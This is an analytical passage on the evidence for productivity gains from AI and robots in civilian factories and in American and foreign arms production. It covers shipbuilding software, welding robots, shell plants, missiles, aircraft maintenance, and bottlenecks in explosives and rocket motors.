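An industry that is already doing well can afford more robots, which would make robots look more useful than they are. To avoid this bias, *Robots at Work* (2015), the discussion paper behind both publications, used records from before robots were common to measure how many of each industry's tasks robots would later be able to do. Industries with many such tasks had a reason to buy robots whether or not business was good. The method isn't perfect, since other new machines may have taken over the same tasks, but the results were similar.

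The same problem is easier to see in individual firms. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that those that bought robots had already been performing better than the others. To correct for this, the study compared changes in output instead of levels, and gave more weight to non-buyers that had resembled the buyers. With these corrections, a 2019 version of the paper reported that robots raised output by 20 to 25 percent within four years and the number of jobs by 10 percent.

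Those two figures imply that output per worker rose by about 9 to 14 percent and the rest of the growth came from hiring. Some of those workers probably came from competitors, because firms without robots lost many jobs. A country's plants can't all grow by taking workers from each other, so the gain per worker is the better guide to what robots would add if every plant had them. The Spanish survey also lacks direct data on how many robots each firm had, as *Robot Adoption at German Plants* notes, so a firm with one robot counts the same as a firm with hundreds.

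French data also show productivity gains. ITIF's *Robot Imports Improved Productivity of French Manufacturing Firms* (2023), a summary by an American think tank, reports that a 1 percent rise in an index of exposure to robots was associated with an extra 0.30 percentage points a year in value added per worker and 0.15 points in sales. The smaller figure for sales may mean that French firms used part of the gain to employ fewer people. The French adopters, too, were larger than other firms and had more highly skilled staff.

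### What happened when American plants adopted AI

In 2021, the US Census Bureau asked the managers of about 28,500 manufacturing plants whether they used AI, which it defined as a system that learns about its environment and then makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8 percent did. Most of those plants used little, and adoption was only about 8 percent when weighted by how much of the work relied on AI. Cost was the most common reason managers gave for holding back (43 percent), followed by difficulty finding a use for AI (28 percent).

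*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary paper by the same team, measured the effect on productivity. In a simple comparison, plants that used more AI produced more. Most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for size and industry. When they also allowed for management, age and the value of the plant's equipment, a plant one standard deviation above another in its use of AI had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity.

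A second test compared about 55,000 firms with their own past performance between 2012 and 2017 and found a loss of around 2 percent for the same step. A third test found a loss of 44 percent. It assumed that plants whose managers saw no lack of AI expertise were more likely to adopt AI, for reasons unrelated to how well the managers otherwise ran the plant.

The 44 percent figure is a poor guide to ordinary plants because it describes only about 3 percent of the sample, the plants that adopted AI heavily only because expertise didn't seem to be an obstacle. These plants were 60 percent less likely than average to be highly digitized, so their AI probably had poor data to work with. Managers who saw no lack of expertise may also have been bad judges of it, and bad management may have caused some of the loss. McElheran and colleagues partly address this possibility by showing that in job shops,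 which make small batches to order, the manager's opinion of the plant's expertise predicted neither AI use nor productivity.

The plants' other records suggest why productivity fell. Plants that adopted more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Plants at least 25 years old also dropped some of their management routines, such as telling line workers the production targets and reviewing performance figures with them. Those routines had helped managers learn about problems from the people who saw them first. By the study's estimate, losing these routines accounts for roughly half of the fall in productivity at older plants.

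Firms that were using AI in production by 2017 and were still operating in 2021 grew faster than other firms over those four years in sales, jobs and output per worker. In younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labor productivity over the period, or only about half a percent a year. The estimate leaves out firms that closed, some of which may have done so because their investment in AI went badly.

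Older firms benefited less. Firms that were trying to enter new markets lost less at first than firms that competed on low costs. Labor productivity was about 40 percent higher at plants that used no AI themselves but belonged to a firm that used it elsewhere, although that estimate comes from the same method as the 44 percent loss and should be read with the same caution.

All of these data predate the language models released from late 2022, and AI in 2026 can do far more, so the results may understate what a plant could gain from AI today. But much of the early loss came from reorganizing the plant, and better software doesn't remove the need for that.

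### The J-curve and the electric motor

Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, because productivity dips before it climbs past its starting point. Part of the dip can be a measurement error, because when engineers spend a year redesigning the work around new software, statisticians count their hours but don't count the new methods as output. McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses in American plants mostly to real disruption. They give the example of an algorithm that has to try many machine settings to find a better one, and the bad settings reduce output.

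A plant that loses 10 percent of its output for one year and then makes 5 percent more than before needs two more years to make up the loss. A state that introduced AI into its plants at the start of a war could therefore have fewer weapons for the first three years than if it had not.

Factory electrification took much longer to raise productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts along the ceilings, and belts carried the power to each machine. At first, many owners who switched to electricity just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

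In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David wrote that electricity supplied under 5 percent of mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after the first central power stations opened. Its share reached about half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and David credited electrification with about half of the acceleration. Factory owners had good reason to wait, because their steam-driven plants still worked and a layout suited to electric power often required a new building.

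AI that is only software should spread faster than electric motors did, because a plant can install a scheduling program without changing its layout. Robots are more like electric motors, since a plant that adds them to a floor designed for people may get only a small part of the benefit.

### Plants designed around automation

Some factories run for long periods with nobody on the floor. Their owners call them "lights-out" plants, since machines don't need lighting. The Japanese robot maker FANUC has long said its robots can build other robots unattended for up to 30 days. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi says the automated plant it opened in Beijing in 2024 runs around the clock and can make 10 million phones a year.

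Both figures come from the companies, and neither measures productivity. FANUC counts the days that machines run alone, which leaves out the people who program them, repair them and make their parts. Xiaomi gives its plant's capacity, and the plant assembles chips, screens and batteries made in other factories. A fair test would compare all the labor behind each phone with the labor at a conventional plant making the same model. If a plant replaced 100 assembly workers with ten, added 40 engineers and technicians, and made the same number of phones, its output per worker would double, but counting only the people on the floor would show a tenfold gain.

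Companies apply to join the World Economic Forum's network of model factories, and the published gains are mostly their own comparisons of a site with its past. The network admits plants because their projects succeeded, so the results show what is possible but can't be used to predict gains at an average plant. Failures get less publicity, though some are well known. McElheran and colleagues mention Tesla, which confirmed that problems with automation had held back Model 3 production.

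### Robots under AI control

Most of the recent publicity has gone to humanoid robots, and the best-documented trial took place at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In February 2025 Brett Adcock, the head of the robot maker Figure AI, said a "fleet" of its humanoids was already performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. But BMW told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March, one robot had practiced a single task outside production hours, and that since then one robot had been doing that task during production.

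Figure AI's trial at BMW lasted 11 months and involved two robots, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). They placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the two robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded 90,000 parts. The 30,000 cars are those for which the robots loaded some of the parts. Without the robots, a worker would have loaded the same parts and BMW would have built the same cars.

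Figure AI aimed for an 84-second cycle, correct placement more than 99 percent of the time, and no human intervention during a shift. It published those goals without the corresponding results, but the totals allow a rough estimate of speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, which over 1,250 hours is an average of 150 seconds per cycle. That average may include time spent waiting for the rest of the line, so the robots themselves may have been faster.

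BMW has since switched to a newer Figure robot, which sorts parts in the order the assembly line needs them, The Robot Report says. In August 2026 a BMW logistics executive said the humanoids were "still slower than humans", though improving quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). In the same article, Ben Armstrong, who directs an industrial research center at MIT, calls humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many of the same jobs. General Motors is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs.

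Chinese companies report better results for some tasks. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a robot called the G2 that taps holes in seat-belt parts. A worker took about 18 seconds per cycle, and the robot took as little as 12.9. At that speed the robot finishes 40 percent more parts an hour, but the line makes more seat belts only if this step was limiting output. The robot's maker says that in another trial a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error.

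Soft materials are harder for robots to handle. Aitu, a Chinese company that makes sewing equipment, told Xinhua that its robots separate pieces of fabric correctly 97 percent of the time, for one type of fabric and one product. It estimates that a robot pays for itself in about 18 months. But a month earlier, its chief executive told the Chinese outlet Tide News (2026) that the robots worked at only 20 to 30 percent of human efficiency. At 25 percent, a robot running around the clock would do about three-quarters as much work as one person on an eight-hour shift. To pay for itself in 18 months, the robot, its power and its repairs could together cost no more than about 13 months of that person's pay.

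Tide News also found that humanoid robots training at a Zeekr car factory had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment. Its reporters asked several manufacturers for permission to watch their robots work, and all declined, most often for the same reason.

### National figures through late 2026

American manufacturing as a whole shows little sign of a gain from AI. Labor productivity in the sector grew by 0.5 percent a year between late 2019 and mid-2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is faster than the 0.1 percent a year of the previous business cycle but far below the average of 2.1 percent since 1987. Over six and a half years, output per hour rose by about 3 percent, compared with 14 percent if it had grown at the long-term rate.

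Growth in manufacturing productivity picked up in the first half of 2026, to an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the first quarter and 2.4 percent in the second. It dropped to 0.3 percent in the third, while productivity across all nonfarm businesses rose at a rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Single quarters are too erratic to prove much. At the end of 2025, for instance, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded manufacturing productivity falling at an annual rate of 1.9 percent.

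Manufacturing productivity rose 1.1 percent in the year to mid-2026, by the earlier data. The Federal Reserve then cut its estimate of the growth in factory output since January 2025 from 4 percent to 2.6 percent, as Chinn (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant*. If the estimates of hours worked don't change and the cut applies evenly over the period, most of the productivity gain will disappear.

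These figures rule out a large gain across all factories, but individual plants could still have gained a lot. If AI raised output per hour by 20 percent wherever plants relied on it, and they relied on it for 8 percent of their work, as they did in 2021, the national average would rise by only 1.6 percent. Ordinary changes in demand over several years could easily hide a gain that small.

### How large a gain the evidence supports

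A reasonable estimate is that output per worker at an existing plant rises 5 to 15 percent over about four years. The Spanish robot buyers were near the top of this range, but they may have made other improvements at the same time. A plant that adds AI software without new machines is likely to gain less, probably after an initial loss, and an old plant whose routines already work well may gain nothing for years. Improvements of 20 to 40 percent are believable for a single step, but they carry over to the whole plant only when that step is the bottleneck.

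New plants designed around automation should do better, since they have no old layout to work around and no existing production to disrupt. Doubling output per worker seems possible for goods that a plant makes in the millions, such as phones. But the evidence for that figure is mostly the history of electrification and companies' own claims. Tesla's trouble with the Model 3 also shows that an ambitious design can delay production.

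AI has so far worked better in high-volume production. American plants that make a few products in a continuous flow had smaller early productivity losses from adopting AI than other plants did. In a job shop, each order may be different, which leaves too few examples of any one product to train a camera system to detect defects.

AI that shortens preparation could favor small batches instead. Suppose engineers need 40 hours to program a machine for a new part, and AI cuts that to four. That saves 13 seconds per part in a run of 10,000, but almost two hours per part in a batch of 20, which could matter more than any other change the plant might make. The 2021 survey could not measure this because the AI models that can write such programs appeared later.

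## AI in shipyards, munitions plants and aircraft factories

The argument's third premise is that gains seen in civilian factories also reach arms plants. A convincing test would compare a plant's deliveries of finished weapons before and after it adopted AI, allowing for changes in workers, machines and orders. Arms makers have mostly published targets or the time saved on a single task, which are weaker evidence.

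### Ship OS and the 160 hours

In December 2025 the US Navy committed $448 million to Ship OS, a production-management system from the software company Palantir. *Navy Invests $448M in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding*, the Navy's announcement as reprinted in Seapower, describes software that combines data from business systems, old databases and daily operations to help managers find bottlenecks. The Navy is starting with submarines. According to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Deploys Artificial Intelligence System*, Ship OS also draws on emails and spreadsheets, and tracks suppliers' performance, labor, machine capacity and inventory.

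The Navy reported that in trials at Electric Boat, the General Dynamics company that builds submarines in New England, planning a submarine schedule took under 10 minutes instead of 160 hours of manual work. It also reported that in trials at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, a government yard that repairs submarines, material reviews took under an hour instead of weeks. The Navy did not explain how it measured either figure.

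TBPN Digest's *Palantir's Mike Gallagher* (2025), a summary of an interview with the head of Palantir's defense business, gives the 160 hours as a weekly total. That is full-time work for four planners, or about 8,300 hours a year, which is about 0.03 percent of the hours that American industry put into submarine construction in 2026. Retraining all four planners as welders would not noticeably speed up deliveries.

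The date a submarine is finished depends on its longest chain of dependent jobs, which engineers call the critical path. If a hull section needs wiring that takes nine months and a valve that takes twelve, a better plan for the wiring doesn't finish the section any sooner. Officials told reporters that Palantir's pay would depend on results such as getting a particular valve in 10 months instead of 12, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025). Getting the valve sooner helps only if the submarine isn't also waiting for something slower. Oakley told Congress that the two Virginia-class submarines the Navy accepted in 2025 were both more than three years late, and a delay that long probably has many causes.

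Faster planning could matter a good deal if it lets a yard plan more often. A schedule that takes a week to prepare is partly out of date by the time it is ready, and a crew may turn up for a job whose parts haven't arrived. If a new schedule takes ten minutes, the yard can send that crew to another job the same morning. Suppose workers lose 10 percent of their hours to waiting and better schedules halve the loss. The yard then gets 95 useful hours out of every 100 instead of 90, or almost 6 percent more work from the same people. That would be worth far more than the planners' time saved, but the Navy would have to measure waiting time on the shop floor to show it.

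The Portsmouth figure may matter more than the Electric Boat figure. If a repair crew can't start until a review is finished, cutting weeks from the review could return a submarine to the fleet weeks earlier.

### What Ship OS achieved in 2026

In its May 2026 shipbuilding plan, the Navy repeated the two trial results and promised to extend the system to more yards and suppliers by the end of the year, according to Army Recognition. On Palantir's second-quarter earnings call, the company's chief technology officer said that a factory worker at a maker of submarine parts had built an AI application that cut production planning from 30–40 days to less than one day (StatementDog, *Palantir Technologies Inc. (PLTR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026).

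The faster planning could take a month off a part's lead time if the supplier used to plan each order before starting production. If its machines were busy with earlier orders during that planning, customers would get their parts no sooner. The executive who reported the change in planning time also had a product to sell.

The contract gives Palantir some reason to go beyond planning. DefenseScoop's *How the new Navy-Palantir ‘ShipOS’ partnership is informed by Project Maven* (2025) describes it as a shared-savings deal that pays the company according to the measured effect of its products. The choice of measure therefore matters a great deal. Hours of office work are easy to count, but proving that software sped up a submarine's delivery requires an estimate of when the submarine would have arrived without it.

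Palantir hopes to reach 100 suppliers during the initial two-year contract. After that, the Navy wants the suppliers to pay for the software themselves. Whether they do will be a fairly good test of its value to them, although a supplier might keep it just to save on clerical work.

The Navy also plans to raise the share of shipbuilding work done at scattered outside sites from roughly 10 percent to 50 percent. If it does, Ship OS will have more to coordinate, much as American aircraft makers needed far more clerical work when they spread production across suppliers in the Second World War.

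### Why American yards built more in 2025

American shipyards have increased their finished output, but AI can explain little of the increase. HII, which owns the Newport News submarine yard, raised shipyard productivity by 14 percent in 2025 and aimed for another 15 percent in 2026, according to Defense One's *HII CEO touts productivity gains* (2026). Electric Boat reported 13 percent more submarine tonnage.

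In its own announcement, HII calls the 14 percent a gain in throughput, the amount of work that passes through the yards. A yard can increase throughput by hiring, without getting more from each hour of labor. HII hired 6,600 workers in 2025, some of whom presumably replaced people who had left. It has also raised wages and sent more work to other companies. Seapower's *HII Details Strategy to Increase Shipbuilding Pace for U.S. Navy* reports that the company planned to outsource more than two million hours of work in 2026, 178 percent more than in 2024.

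HII signed its first agreement on AI-controlled welding in February 2026, so that technology can't have contributed to the 2025 result. General Dynamics credits the increase at Electric Boat to several years of investment, according to the State of Connecticut's *Groton-based submarine manufacturer Electric Boat sees exceptional revenue growth in late 2025*. The planning trial there may have helped a little. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain with AI* reports that the trials saved hundreds of hours of labor, which is tiny for a shipyard. Phebe Novakovic, the chief executive of General Dynamics, told investors that the supply chain was still the constraint on production.

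### Robots that weld and inspect ships

Car factories have used welding robots for decades, but they are harder to use in shipyards. A car plant brings thousands of identical bodies to a fixed robot. In a shipyard the joints vary, heat warps the steel, and much of the work is inside a structure too large to move. AI can help by finding the joint in a camera or laser image and adjusting the torch as the gap changes.

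HII is working with two American companies: Path Robotics, which makes AI welding systems, and GrayMatter Robotics, which automates surface preparation, coating and inspection. *HII partners with Path Robotics, GrayMatter Robotics to accelerate shipbuilding* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) describes a plan to combine their machines in one production line, with demonstrations in 2026 and a full pilot in 2027. In August 2026, HII signed production agreements worth up to $900 million with the two companies, with terms that depend on performance, according to *HII signs up to $900M agreement with Path Robotics, GrayMatter Robotics* (The Robot Report, 2026). Path has also put its welding model on a four-legged robot that can walk to the work.

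Human welders spend much of a shift positioning parts, climbing into place and cleaning up, while a robot can spend more of it welding. If welding takes 15 percent of the labor hours in a ship and robots halve that, the yard saves 7.5 percent of its labor. That is enough to build about 8 percent more ships if labor is the only limit. The saving would be smaller on a submarine if the robots could weld only the simpler structures.

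A bad weld can cancel out much of the benefit of faster welding, since it may ruin an expensive part or force workers to cut out the weld and start again. The Navy must also approve the welding process before a yard can use it on critical joints. Automated inspection may therefore be as useful as faster welding. In 2024 HII told the Navy that some Newport News welders had knowingly broken welding procedures, and a system that records every weld would have made such violations easier to find. Gecko Robotics, an American company, uses wall-climbing robots to inspect naval ships with ultrasound.

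### South Korean and Chinese yards

South Korea's automation programs are more ambitious than the American ones and serve yards with many more orders. HD Hyundai, the country's largest shipbuilder, aims to raise productivity and cut construction time by 30 percent each by 2030. Its plan combines a digital model of the yard, welding robots and production software, some of it from Palantir. If every ship spent 30 percent less time in the dock, each dock could turn out 43 percent more ships, provided the engines and steel arrived in time.

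These are the company's own goals for 2030. The yards that may reach them build mainly commercial ships, often in series of nearly identical vessels, and robots are better suited to this work than to building submarines. American law generally bars the Navy from having its ships built abroad, so South Korean companies have to bring their methods to American yards. One of them, Hanwha, bought the Philadelphia shipyard in 2024 and hopes to raise the yard's output from one or two ships a year to as many as 20. Most of that increase would need new docks, equipment and workers.

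China's industry ministry issued a three-year plan in December 2018 to spread digital design and automated cutting, welding and painting through the country's main shipyards. China was already launching warships much faster than the United States, so automation under the plan can't have created its lead. It may have helped Chinese yards keep up their pace as wages rose and fewer young people wanted to weld.

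### Anduril's submarine yard

In October 2026 the White House and Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, announced plans for a yard near Baltimore called Arsenal-2. It will make large components of Virginia-class submarines for Electric Boat and Newport News to assemble. *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard* (Harper, 2026) reports that Anduril will invest $3.7 billion and that the Navy has awarded it a contract worth up to $2.9 billion. The yard should start operating in 2030 and increase its output after that. Meanwhile, the company is setting up a plant in California to make simpler parts such as torpedo tubes.

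Anduril's production software, ArsenalOS, will connect the flow of materials, inspections and paperwork and give workers digital instructions. The company also plans to split complicated jobs into simpler ones so that it can use less experienced workers. Ford and Boeing did much the same when they built bombers in the 1940s.

Shephard's *Anduril’s $6.6bn wager on fixing America’s submarine bottleneck* argues that Anduril carries most of the risk because the Navy has linked its payments to demonstrated production. Williams (2026) reports in *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play* that President Trump said the government would have a stake of about 40 percent in the yard. That stake may return some of the risk to taxpayers.

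Shephard puts current output at 1.1 to 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year. If output doubles in the 2030s, it will be hard to say how much AI contributed, because Arsenal-2 will also have added more than two million square feet of floor space and a new workforce. Comparing labor hours for the same component at Arsenal-2 and at an older yard would be more informative than counting submarines.

### Shells and missiles

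The automated shell plant at Mesquite, Texas, shows the risk of relying on new production lines. General Dynamics opened it in May 2024 to make bodies for 155 mm artillery shells. Its three planned lines were together supposed to make 30,000 a month, almost a third of the Army's goal. The Turkish company Repkon supplied machines that form the steel, and robots move the heavy bodies between steps.

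In 2025 the Army warned General Dynamics that it might end the contract because the plant's new lines were behind schedule. The delay came in getting the lines running; the plant already had a building, money and a customer for every shell it could make. Each year of delay means up to 360,000 fewer shell bodies than the full planned rate would yield. Older plants therefore had to provide most of the growth in American shell production.

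The Mesquite plant relies mainly on conventional automation. Shell bodies of one type are identical, so a robot can repeat the same motions without AI. AI could improve inspection or predict breakdowns once the lines work. It could also help engineers find faults during start-up, which might have been more useful there than a small gain in speed.

Lockheed Martin broke ground in January 2026 on a Munitions Acceleration Center in Camden, Arkansas, where it assembles Patriot interceptors. The company wants to train workers there in robotics and digital manufacturing. The center will therefore contribute to missile output indirectly, and its effect will be hard to separate from that of the larger plants and multiyear orders Lockheed is also counting on.

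Some newer companies are changing how rocket motors are made. Traditionally, workers mix a large batch of propellant, pour it into a motor case and let it harden for days. X-Bow prints some of its propellant, and Ursa Major prints motor cases. Anduril, which uses a bladeless mixer and smaller batches, opened a motor plant in Mississippi in 2025 with a target of 6,000 motors a year by the end of 2026. Most of the promised increase in output comes from new equipment and plants, although software can adjust the mixing and check X-ray images for cracks.

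Manufacturers can change the design of cheap missiles more freely. Anduril says its Barracuda cruise missiles take half as long to produce as competing missiles, have half as many parts and need 95 percent fewer tools. The company hasn't said which missiles it compared them with, and the figures are based on the design rather than on missiles delivered. It is still plausible that the Barracuda is easier to build, because an engineer starting from scratch can leave out a difficult joint, while the maker of an established missile may have to repeat expensive tests after changing one.

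### Aircraft factories

Anduril announced its first large factory, Arsenal-1, in January 2025. It planned to spend about $1 billion on a five-million-square-foot plant near Columbus, Ohio, that would eventually make tens of thousands of military systems a year. That total includes small drones and missiles as well as jets, so it can't be compared with the output of a fighter plant.

Anduril's plant was due to start production in 2026 with the Fury, which the US Air Force calls the YFQ-44A. Even if production started on time, the aircraft built that year would be the first from a new line, when labor per aircraft is normally highest. Orders also limit output, since the Air Force planned to buy only 100 to 150 uncrewed fighters in its first batch, and General Atomics could compete with Anduril for them. A factory built for very large numbers could therefore run far below capacity for its first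 years.

Anduril designed the Fury to be easier to build than a crewed fighter. It uses a business jet engine, and the company says ordinary machine shops can make parts that would normally need a specialist supplier. General Atomics builds several uncrewed aircraft around the same core, so workers can apply what they learn on one model to the next. The simpler parts would save labor whether a person or software flew the jet, so only the savings from leaving out the cockpit should be credited to AI weapons.

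Boeing's T-7A training jet shows that easier assembly may do little to speed up delivery. Boeing designed the aircraft with detailed digital models and reported an 80 percent cut in assembly hours. The Air Force ordered it in 2018 and expected it to be ready for use in 2024, but problems with the ejection seat, flight-control software and parts delayed it by about three years or more.

Production of the F-35 fighter already uses a good deal of automation. In California, Northrop Grumman builds the center of the fuselage on a line modeled on car plants, and robots drill holes inside air ducts where people can barely fit. Such machines save labor and improve accuracy, but they could not shorten the wait for finished F-35s that sat in storage until they could be upgraded. Robots can also fail at work that people do well. In 2019 Boeing gave up on robots that fastened together fuselage sections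 of its 777 airliner and went back to mechanics with simpler guided tools.

### Repairing aircraft that already exist

AI in maintenance avoids most of these delays, because the aircraft are already built and tested. About 62 percent of the US Air Force's aircraft were fit for at least one of their missions on an average day in fiscal 2024. In a fleet of roughly 5,000, each extra percentage point would make about 50 more aircraft usable. A gain of three points would add about 150, as many as the largest planned first batch of uncrewed fighters, though the added aircraft would include tankers and trainers as well as fighters.

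The Air Force uses software from C3 AI to search maintenance records and sensor data for signs of failure. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of the company's contract from $100 million to $450 million. The increase reflects confidence in the system but doesn't measure how many more aircraft can fly.

GAO found in 2022 that the American armed forces had made limited progress on predictive maintenance, even though Pentagon policy had called for it since 2007. The services reported some successes but did not consistently track the results. A squadron's readiness can also improve because it flies less or receives more spare parts, so a useful study would compare similar squadrons with and without predictive maintenance software.

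A correct warning also doesn't help if there is no replacement part. Warnings can even increase the demand for parts. If a pump lasts 1,000 flying hours on average and warnings prompt mechanics to replace it after 900, the air force will need 11 percent more pumps. Replacing pumps early may still be worthwhile, because a planned replacement can be done overnight, while a failure far from base could ground the aircraft for a week.

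### Which arms have most to gain

The results so far are much better for individual tasks than for finished weapons:

| Program | Announced target | Gain in a task | Gain in finished output from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship OS | More submarines, sooner | Schedule planning cut from 160 hours to under 10 minutes (Navy) | None reported |
| HII welding and finishing robots | Full pilot in 2027 | None reported | None; the 14 percent rise in 2025 came first |
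| HD Hyundai's automated yard | 30 percent higher productivity by 2030 | Not comparable with naval work | Not established |
| Arsenal-2 | First operations in 2030 | None yet | None yet |
| Mesquite shell plant | 30,000 shell bodies a month | Not established | None shown; lines late in 2025 |
| Anduril's Barracuda missiles | Large-scale production | Half the production time of rivals (Anduril) | Not established |
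| Arsenal-1 | Tens of thousands of systems a year | Not established | Too early to measure |
| Air Force predictive maintenance | More aircraft fit to fly | Some successes (the services) | Not established |

In new production, AI probably helps most with cheap missiles and small uncrewed aircraft. Their makers can change the design to suit the factory, and long runs of similar parts give inspection software plenty of examples to learn from. An air force that expects to lose the weapon may also accept a simpler finish and shorter tests. There is much less room for such changes in crewed fighters and nuclear submarines, where a fault can kill the crew.

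Ukraine doubled its drone output in about a year, largely by adding workshops where people assembled the drones by hand. A manufacturer can grow very quickly without AI when labor is available and the product is simple. Automation is more useful when workers are scarce or wages are high, as in the United States.

Submarines offer a larger saving per unit than missiles, but the extra output arrives slowly. A 10 percent cut in labor might allow an 11 percent rise in output, which at 1.2 submarines a year is one extra submarine every seven or eight years. The same percentage gain would give a plant making 2,000 missiles a year about 220 more, which could enter service as they were finished. Repair could help sooner than either, because a modest improvement applies to the whole existing fleet and doesn't have to wait for a new factory.

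## The materials, parts, skills and tests that limit arms output

The scarcest input limits arms output, however much the others improve. A missile plant that doubles its assembly speed still needs a rocket motor, a seeker and a warhead for each missile. If it can get 50 motors, 80 seekers and 120 warheads a month, it can finish only 50 missiles. Using AI to double the supply of warheads would not change that, while using it to double the supply of motors would raise output to 80, a gain of 60 percent, because the plant would then run out of seekers.

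A similar rule applies to time when one crew or dock has to finish each step before starting the next. Suppose welding takes 30 percent of the time a ship spends in dock. If AI halves the welding time, the total falls by 15 percent, and the dock can turn out about 18 percent more ships (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). Cutting the time for every step by 15 percent would have the same effect. If welding took no time, the total would fall by 30 percent, and output would rise by only 43 percent. In general, if a step takes a share p of the time and AI makes it s times faster, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p + p/s). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

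### Shell bodies, castings and forgings

American artillery ammunition shows how a shortage of one part can limit output. Some plants forge steel into hollow shell bodies, and others fill the bodies with explosive. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) describes a July report by the Pentagon's inspector general, which found that the filling plants were on course to reach a capacity of 140,000 rounds a month by December 2027. Without the plant at Mesquite, Texas, the forging plants could supply at most 71,000 bodies a month, so about half of the filling capacity would go unused.

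Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the inspector general's figures for each forging plant:

| Plant | Monthly goal | Output in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |

The inspector general called metal parts "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 rounds a month, according to Army Times (2026). But the plants' March output totaled about 46,000 shell bodies, while the Army was producing only 36,000 rounds. Either another step was also limiting production, or the two figures measure different things.

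If AI raised output at the three working plants by 15 percent, which is near the top of the gains civilian factories have made with robots, the Army would get about 7,000 more shell bodies a month. Getting the Mesquite plant to work as planned would add 30,000 a month.

The Mesquite plant already had many robots. ProPublica, which interviewed 36 current and former employees of the company and the government, found that General Dynamics had bought Turkish machines built for an older shell made of a different steel. The Army signed the contract without seeing the machines make the newer shell. In Texas, the machines cracked or bent the steel, and robot arms dropped red-hot blocks and caught fire. The Army puts the cost at $533 million. General Dynamics says this account is a mischaracterization, but the inspector general also found that the plant had made no usable shell bodies. AI could have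 guided the robot arms better, but the presses would still have ruined shells. A good simulation of the newer steel might have exposed the problem before the Army paid for three production lines.

Ships and submarines need much larger castings and forgings, which come from a few foundries. Software that predicts how metal will cool can reduce the number of flawed castings, and 3D printing can replace some of the smaller castings. A large increase in output would still require more big furnaces and presses.

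### Explosives

American shells, bombs and warheads rely heavily on two explosives, RDX and TNT. Only one American plant, at Holston in Tennessee, makes RDX. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the country had five plants in 1980 that could make about 119 million pounds a year. By 2006 only Holston was left, and it made under 7 million pounds.

The U.S. Army is trying to raise annual capacity from about 8 million pounds to 15 million, according to *America’s Munitions Bottleneck Is Becoming A National Security Problem* (2026). Russia has invested in a new RDX line in Siberia with an estimated capacity of 6,000 metric tons (13 million pounds) a year, which is close to the American target and enough for more than a million artillery shells.

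The Army hopes to more than double RDX output by July 2028, but outside analysts doubt it can. The Army also wants to finish a second production center, in Kentucky, before 2031 (Peck, 2026, *US Army plans research center to boost explosives production*).

The United States stopped making TNT in 1986, apart from a brief restart in 2005. Russia and China have stopped selling it to the United States, whose main supplier is now Poland's Nitro-Chem. Nitro-Chem makes about 10,000 tons a year and also sells to Germany, Britain, France and Ukraine. A second Polish line should double that output in three to four years. A new American plant is due in February 2029, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army commits $404M to build its first TNT plant*. A subsidiary of Repkon, the Turkish company whose machines failed at Mesquite, is to build it.

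AI probably can't increase explosives output much soon. Better control of the chemical reactions might get somewhat more explosive from the same equipment, but doubling output takes new reactors and more raw materials. One of these, acetic anhydride, is also used to make heroin, so international controls make it hard to buy more at short notice.

Automation could make the work safer. In October 2025, an explosion at a Tennessee supplier killed 16 people. An American startup, Critical Materials Group, is developing small automated lines that keep workers away from the most dangerous steps. Its chief executive says testing and certifying a changed process can take 18 to 24 months, which discourages manufacturers from making small improvements. Even if an AI tool found a better setting in a week, a plant could still wait two years to use it.

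### Solid rocket motors

Nearly every major American missile uses a solid rocket motor. The number of American companies making these motors fell from six to two between 2000 and 2015. The number of suppliers of materials and parts for the motors fell from 5,000 to 1,000 over two decades, according to one estimate in GAO's *Solid Rocket Motors*.

The Pentagon expects to receive about 2,100 air and missile defense interceptors in 2027, against a goal of roughly 5,000 a year. SpaceNews reports these figures in *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck*, citing *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense*, a CSIS study by Rumbaugh and Karako that identifies the motors as a bottleneck. Two motor makers and a missile maker helped pay for the study, and all three would gain from larger orders.

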